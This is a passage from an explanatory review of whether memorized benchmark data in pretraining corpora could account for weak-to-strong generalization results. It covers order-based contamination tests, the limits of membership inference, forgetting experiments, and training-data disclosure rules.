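| BoolQ | 0.421 | 0.543 | 0.861 | 0.903 | 0.946 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.513 | 0.638 | 0.364 | 0.902 | 0.236 |
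| PIQA | 0.877 | 0.966 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.619 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.318 | 0.001 | 0.686 | 0.929 | 0.795 |

Oren and colleagues found no evidence that any of the models assigned a higher likelihood to BoolQ's published order than to shuffled orders. Across all eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of pervasive contamination. The main exception was Mistral's result on ARC-Easy, but it is only borderline significant given that they ran nearly 40 tests. They also found signs of mild MMLU contamination in Llama 2 and Mistral.

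Oren and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to have seen most of these test sets more than two to ten times. The limit could be higher, since popular models usually train on far more than 20 billion tokens, which dilutes each copy. But a 7-billion-parameter model can also memorize more than the model they used for the check. Either way, the results don't rule out that Llama 2 trained on one complete copy of BoolQ, including the answers.

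### Why scattered items escape the order test

The order test works only if the model has learned which item follows which. Suppose a pretraining corpus contains 500 SciQ questions, each quoted with its answer on a different web page. The model may memorize all 500 answers, but no page places a question next to its neighbour in the published file, so the model will assign the published order no higher probability than any other.

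The order test would also miss a complete copy in a different order. Instruction collections are a likely source of such copies, since developers often shuffle items from many datasets together. If a developer had added SciQ to the pretraining data through a shuffled collection, the student would have trained on thousands of correct answers without the order test detecting it.

The test can also give a false positive if the published order isn't random. This could affect CosmosQA, because workers wrote up to two questions about each blog passage. If the file lists questions about the same passage together, any competent model will easily predict the second copy of the passage, and shuffling will separate the two copies. Keeping those questions together during the shuffle would avoid this.

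The order test needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which anyone can calculate for Llama 3 8B or the Qwen models. It also takes fairly little compute. Oren and colleagues could check 65 files on a 7-billion-parameter model in less than a day.

### Can membership inference prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that most membership tests can never provide convincing evidence about a real commercial model. Their argument concerns the false-positive rate, the probability that a test would flag a text if the model had not trained on it.

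To measure a membership-inference test's false-positive rate on a text, one would have to train the same model many times without that text and count how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders can't do this for a model like GPT-4 because they lack the training data and the money. Instead, they usually run the test on other texts the model can't have seen and count how many it flags.

Zhang and colleagues object that the false-positive rate on comparison texts can differ from the rate for the text being tested. Suppose a model trained without a certain text would still, by chance, have a low loss on it in half of all training runs, but would never have a low loss on any of the comparison texts. The auditor would estimate a false-positive rate of 0%, although the true rate for this text is 50%. The comparison texts may also be newer than the tested text or differ from it in style, as in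 WikiMIA. Researchers can try to remove such differences, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting tests have little power and apply to few texts.

They accept some kinds of evidence, however. One is long verbatim output of the kind that completion tests look for, which a model would almost never produce by chance. Another relies on randomness that the data's owner added before publication. The owner picks a string at random from a large set of possible strings and includes it in the published file. Such a string is called a canary. An auditor later ranks all the possible strings by their loss under the model. If the model never saw the file, the chosen string is no more likely than any other to come near the top:

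false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

Here k is the lowest rank the auditor will accept as evidence. If the chosen string ranks first among 1,000 possible strings, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. This bound holds without any knowledge of the training data, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of string.

A canary string can't be used to detect training on copies of BoolQ, SciQ or CosmosQA that went online without one, or on a web page that quoted a few questions but left out the string. But researchers who create a new dataset for weak-to-strong experiments could easily add canaries and then check whether later models had trained on the file.

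If a dataset's creators shuffled it before publication, the published order was chosen at random from all possible orders, so the order test has a known false-positive rate. Oren and colleagues urge dataset creators to shuffle their data and to announce that they have done so. For existing datasets, an auditor can only look for signs that the order isn't random and run the test on a model that can't have seen the data, as Oren and colleagues did with BioMedLM.

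A third reply to the argument is that a dataset's creators could write, say, 2,000 questions, publish 1,000 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. The secret questions would be an ideal comparison set for dataset inference, because they would differ from the published ones only by chance.

Zhang and colleagues reject this method too, because publishing a text can change the rest of the web. If other sites quote a published question, the test may flag it even though the model never trained on the original file. That would be a false accusation in a copyright dispute, but it matters much less for weak-to-strong experiments, where the concern is whether the student's pretraining data contained the questions and answers in any form.

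The test questions for BoolQ and CosmosQA are public but the answers are not, so the test splits can serve as a rough control for label memorization. A pretrained model that had memorized the published answers should do better on the validation questions than on the test questions. A clear gap would be evidence that the model had been exposed to the answers, which a low loss on a passage is not. The comparison would be fair only if the two splits were equally difficult, and it would need the cooperation of whoever holds the test answers.

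## What can be concluded when the corpus is secret

Most students in weak-to-strong experiments were pretrained on secret data. A student trained on the web probably saw at least a few items from BoolQ or SciQ, since both datasets are public. But that doesn't show how many items it saw, whether the answers came with them, or whether it still remembered them at the end of pretraining. A negative contamination test can't rule out that the student saw the items, because models can forget a few copies of a question almost completely.

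### Which students outsiders can check

The evidence available depends on how much the developer has released.

| Evidence | Pythia, OLMo | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | GPT-4 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside search of the pretraining corpus | yes | no | no |
| Developer's own overlap search | not needed | for some models and datasets, such as Llama 3 and BoolQ | an overall verdict on GPT-4 |
| Completion tests | yes | yes, including on base models | mostly on chat versions |
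| Tests that use the model's probabilities | yes | yes | not on the models used as students |

Yao and colleagues used only models whose pretraining corpora anyone can search. Pythia-1B supervised Pythia-6.9B, and OLMo-1B supervised OLMo-7B. The training data were HH-RLHF and CAI-Harmless, a set of harmlessness comparisons, both from 2022. Pythia's corpus, The Pile, dates from 2020, so the Pythia models cannot have seen either dataset in pretraining. OLMo's corpus, Dolma, is newer than both datasets, so only a search could show whether it contains them.

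Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment on 154 pretraining checkpoints of the Pythia student and 317 of the OLMo student. Weak-to-strong training essentially failed on the first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints, improved as pretraining continued, and then levelled off. OLMo followed much the same pattern. Students can therefore outperform their supervisors on preference data without having seen the answers. Memorized answers might matter more on BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA.

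With saved versions of Pythia, a researcher could also find a SciQ question in The Pile, work out when it appeared in Pythia's training, and check whether the model's accuracy on that question rose soon afterwards. But even an open corpus takes work to search. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports in a footnote that testing OLMo 2's training data for contamination was harder than expected, because most methods need a massive index.

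Outsiders have the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models but not their training data, and they often cannot tell why a model does well. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, gives an example from HellaSwag. Some HellaSwag items come from WikiHow and others from ActivityNet, a collection of video descriptions. Models that score well on HellaSwag tend to do much better on the WikiHow items than on the ActivityNet items. They may have read the WikiHow pages in pretraining, or larger models may just be much better at WikiHow items. The researchers could not separate these explanations even for OLMo 2, whose data are public.

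The GPT-4 family is the hardest case. OpenAI has not released the base models that Burns and colleagues used, so anyone testing a public version of GPT-4 is testing a different model. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 technical report that contamination had very little effect on the reported results, but Bordt and colleagues note that later research often disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, its conclusion about GPT-4's published scores is weak evidence of whether a student model memorized SciQ.

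### From the public web to the student

The usual argument for exposure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The dataset is on the public web.
2. The student was pretrained on text from the web.
3. Therefore, the student saw the dataset.

The first premise is true of BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA, but dataset creators often distribute compressed files, which a system that extracts text from web pages may skip. The questions are more likely to enter a student's pretraining data through a tutorial, a research paper or an uncompressed copy on a code-hosting site. The premise is false for OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons and for the test answers of BoolQ and CosmosQA, which the creators withheld.

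The second premise is true of nearly every recent language model, but it doesn't establish which pages the developer used or when they were collected. Part of a corpus can be much older than the corpus's release date. RedPajama, for example, came out in 2023 but includes C4, which dates from April 2019, before BoolQ existed.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because developers discard most of what they collect. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) shows several ways a page can be excluded from training data. It presents a set of open models built for studying memorization, trained on data from DCLM-baseline, a filtered and deduplicated selection from Common Crawl.

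DCLM's developers used a model to choose which web pages to keep. Such a filter might reject a page of raw dataset records as poor writing, or keep a science quiz because it looks educational. An outsider who doesn't know the filter cannot predict whether it would keep a given page.

If fifty sites host the same copy of SciQ, deduplication may leave only one. The student is still trained on that copy, but is much less likely to memorize it. Deduplication may also keep every page that quotes the same question within different text.

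Wei and colleagues trained some models on 500 billion tokens and others on a random 100 billion of the same tokens. A document in the larger corpus had only about a one-in-five chance of being in the smaller one.

Before training Hubble on DCLM-baseline, the researchers removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus, that matched texts they planned to insert themselves, including questions from HellaSwag and PIQA. Someone who knew only that Hubble was trained on DCLM-baseline could easily and wrongly conclude that its training data included web pages containing those questions.

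How much these losses matter depends on how widely a question has spread. If each web page that contains it has a probability p of ending up in the corpus, and n such pages exist, then:

probability of at least one copy = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each page independently has a 1% chance of being in the corpus, a question that appears on 10 pages has about a 10% chance of being included, and a question on 100 pages has about a 63% chance.

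Now suppose each of SciQ's 13,679 questions is on its own page and nowhere else. About 137 questions would be in the corpus, so the statement "the student was trained on SciQ" would be true for only 1% of the questions. If all the questions were on a single page instead, there would be a 1% chance that the corpus contained the whole dataset and a 99% chance that it contained none of it. These situations would affect a weak-to-strong experiment very differently, but the argument from the public web gives no way to distinguish them.

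### Why a public crawl is only a proxy

Researchers can remove some of the guesswork by counting matches in a public crawl, but that crawl is not the secret corpus. The share of OpenbookQA questions with heavy matches doubled between two Common Crawl releases a month apart, so the share in a company's corpus would depend on which release it used, even before the company applied its own filters.

Corpus size also matters, because a larger corpus has more chances to include a SciQ question. Hubble's larger corpus has 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, 30 times as many. A search of Hubble's corpus could therefore easily miss a question that appears in Llama 3's. But each copy in the larger corpus is also a smaller share of the training data.

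Companies add material to their pretraining data that no crawl contains, such as licensed books, synthetic text and collections of labelled datasets. A public crawl is therefore better evidence about whether a dataset was included by accident than about whether a company added it deliberately.

Public corpora are most useful as a proxy when the result is extreme. If every public corpus contained most of a dataset with its answers, a private corpus built from the same web would very likely contain some of it. The findings for BoolQ and CosmosQA are far from that extreme, and nobody appears to have reported a search for SciQ.

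### Inserting questions and watching models forget them

Researchers can also test the model, but a model that shows no sign of having trained on a question may have trained on it and then forgotten it. To measure how often this happens, Bordt and colleagues trained language models from scratch and added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the pretraining text. The questions came from seven benchmarks, and 6.48% were from BoolQ. The researchers inserted different groups of questions between 4 and 144 times, at random places, and held out another 10,000. They measured the advantage from exposure as a model's accuracy on the inserted questions minus its accuracy on the held-out ones.

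The advantage depended heavily on how much other text the model read. A common rule from research on DeepMind's Chinchilla model holds that the best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues measure training as a multiple of that amount:

multiple = (training tokens) / (20 × parameters)

For a model with 124 million parameters, a multiple of 1 is about 2.5 billion tokens. At a multiple of 2, this model had an advantage of 18 percentage points on questions that had appeared 12 times. At a multiple of 15, the advantage was too small to detect. These figures are averages over all seven benchmarks, so they don't show how large the advantage was on BoolQ.

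Model size had the opposite effect. The table gives the accuracy of models trained at a multiple of 1, in percent.

| Parameters | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The difference was larger still when models of different sizes were trained on the same amount of text. After 7 billion tokens, four copies gave the smallest model a 5-point advantage and the largest a 20-point advantage. A student could therefore retain answers that its supervisor did not, even if both were trained on the same corpus.

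The same formula gives rough estimates for real models. Pythia's token count is inferred from Wei and colleagues' statement that Hubble's 500 billion tokens are about 1.6 times Pythia's total.

| Model | Role in weak-to-strong work | Training tokens | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | supervisor | about 300 billion | about 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | student | about 300 billion | about 2 |
| OLMo-7B | student | 2.46 trillion | about 17.5 |
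| Llama 3 8B | student | about 15 trillion | about 94 |

If the results for small models carry over, Pythia-6.9B would retain repeated questions that Pythia-1B had forgotten, and Llama 3 8B would have forgotten far more than either OLMo-7B or Pythia-6.9B. That would make Llama 3 a safer choice of student than one might expect from its very large corpus. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do the same calculation for the GPT-4 family.

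### When the student saw the question

Where a question appears in the training data matters, as well as how many times it appears. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the questions between multiples of 1 and 2, then continued training the 124-million-parameter model on clean text. At a multiple of 3, the model still had an advantage on every group of inserted questions. By a multiple of 7, the advantage was gone, even on questions that had appeared 144 times.

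Models fully forgot the inserted questions only when they trained on new text. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage in predicting those questions shrank but never disappeared. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with evenly spread copies and a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained to a multiple of 7. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19. A long training run therefore doesn't erase everything, because the model keeps seeing a popular question if web pages throughout the corpus repeat it.

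Bordt and colleagues also tested a larger model, a partly trained OLMo-7B, by inserting HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA into its training data four times each. Average accuracy rose by 17 points. They then continued ordinary pretraining, and after 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain had disappeared. The model had no significant advantage left on WinoGrande or ARC-Easy, but kept about 2 points on each of HellaSwag and PIQA. The experiment did not include BoolQ.

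OLMo-1B, the smaller model, forgot faster. The two models' forgetting curves matched when the researchers allowed the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of their sizes. A student several times larger than its supervisor might therefore need several times as much further training to forget the same questions.

Part of the reason for forgetting is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. With a constant learning rate γ and a weight decay of λ, the share of an early update that survives after T further steps is:

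share remaining = (1 − γλ)ᵀ

If the learning rate γ is 0.0003 and the weight decay λ is 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what is left of an update, so about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues applied this calculation to two large models, using the changing learning rates of real training runs. They estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama estimate assumes a weight decay of 0.1. In their experiments, forgetting was faster than the formula predicted, so the true shares may be higher.

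None of this offers much reassurance about data added late in pretraining. *Gaperon* reports that including full benchmark test sets late in training substantially affected its models' final performance. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized a text less when it was inserted early in pretraining. Developers who use instruction collections often add them near the end of pretraining, so models would have the least time to forget the answers in those collections.

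### What a negative test can show

In early trials by Bordt and colleagues, inserting a single copy of each question in the training data changed accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, about their margin of error, even though they were comparing thousands of questions with known exposure. An outsider testing Llama 3 on BoolQ has no such comparison and would be very unlikely to notice a single copy.

An invented example shows how little a negative result may change. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 70% chance that a corpus contains one copy of SciQ. The test detects a single copy 10% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the result is negative, the probability that the corpus contains SciQ becomes:

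(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 69%

If a careful test finds no advantage on SciQ, that is better evidence that the student hasn't retained the dataset than that it was never trained on it. The investigator therefore learns almost nothing about the corpus. The result may still be useful for interpreting the experiment, because a student can't benefit from answers it no longer retains at all.

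A model can retain a trace of test data that doesn't change its answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters with different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated ones did. Yet a single copy made most of the models better at predicting the solutions than the researchers estimated they could have become with unlimited computing power and no copies.

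Schaeffer and colleagues note that this may conflict with findings that membership inference barely works on pretrained models. Dilution could explain much of the difference. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, roughly 0.02% of their largest model's training tokens. In Llama 3's corpus, one copy would be about 2,000 times more diluted.

Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that weak-to-strong training would not revive such a trace, at least for small models. When they finetuned their models on MATH's training problems, the heavily contaminated ones became worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized. But a weak-to-strong student's situation is different, because it trains on labels for items it may have seen before.

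The forgetting experiments have other limits. Bordt and colleagues inserted only exact copies and tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. They cite earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from training on reworded questions, and suggest that their own models may be too small to benefit from this. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, contaminated models did no better than clean ones once the problems were reworded, perhaps also because the models were small. GPT-4 could benefit from training on reworded questions, and contamination could still raise its scores on reworded problems.

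Wei and colleagues extended the evidence to 8 billion parameters with their *Hubble* models. They found that a text with a given number of copies is memorized less in a larger corpus, which agrees with the other studies. The models would also make unusually good students, because the researchers randomly chose which HellaSwag and PIQA questions to insert in the corpus and inserted each one between 0 and 256 times. Both datasets are among the 22 in the original weak-to-strong study. An experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model as supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter model as student could compare the student's gains on the inserted questions with its gains on those left out, which no experiment on GPT-4 or Llama 3 can do.

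### Why the published results don't settle it

If remembered answers drive weak-to-strong generalization, students should recover more of the performance gap on the datasets they saw most. Outsiders can't check this for the original study because they don't know how much the student saw of each dataset or how much of the gap it recovered on each. OpenAI keeps the corpus secret, and Burns and colleagues put the 22 datasets in random order and labelled their results by number.

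Publishing the dataset names would help no one much, including OpenAI's own researchers, unless they also released exposure figures. Having both would make the comparison simple, but with only 22 datasets, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant.

EleutherAI tested the same datasets under their real names, and Meta has published overlap figures for Llama 3. But only five of the 22 datasets are in the part of Meta's table discussed earlier, and EleutherAI set aside one of those, OpenbookQA, along with three others. Even a correlation of 0.9 across the remaining four could easily be due to chance. Meta's figure for BoolQ may also mostly reflect Wikipedia passages.

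EleutherAI set aside four datasets, OpenbookQA and three datasets of ethical judgements. All three models, including the small Qwen supervisor, had near-perfect scores on them, which shows that a high score alone is not evidence of memorized answers.

Memorization could explain these scores only if Meta's and Alibaba's corpora both contained nearly all the items with their answers, and the supervisor remembered them. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, a small model needed about 144 copies of each question to get 96% of them right. It is more plausible that the task is easy or that a formatting error reveals the label. The scores also leave no performance gap to recover, so these four datasets can't show whether weak-to-strong generalization occurred.

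Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The larger students may have understood the task better, or they may have remembered more of the answers from pretraining. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a student's performance on items it had seen with its performance on equally difficult items it had not.

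### What disclosure rules would reveal

Laws on training data could make some of this inference unnecessary, but the main ones require too little detail. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers must follow a template, issued by the European Commission in July 2025, in which they name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text. SciQ is far too small to count as a large dataset. The list of domains might include a code-hosting site, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had kept a page containing SciQ.

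California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and the approximate number of data points. A summary that described a web crawl as a single source would not mention SciQ. If a developer had added an instruction collection and named it, readers could look up whether that collection included SciQ, but not whether the developer had filtered those questions out.

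The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose, including about their data. A good score might lead readers to a useful document, but it can't show whether SciQ was in a corpus.

A developer could answer the question without publishing any of its data. It would only have to search its corpus for each dataset and report how many passages, how many questions, and how many questions with their correct answers it found. For weak-to-strong experiments, the search would need to cover the training and validation splits as well as the test split, and the developer would need to say at what stage of pretraining it used the matching documents.
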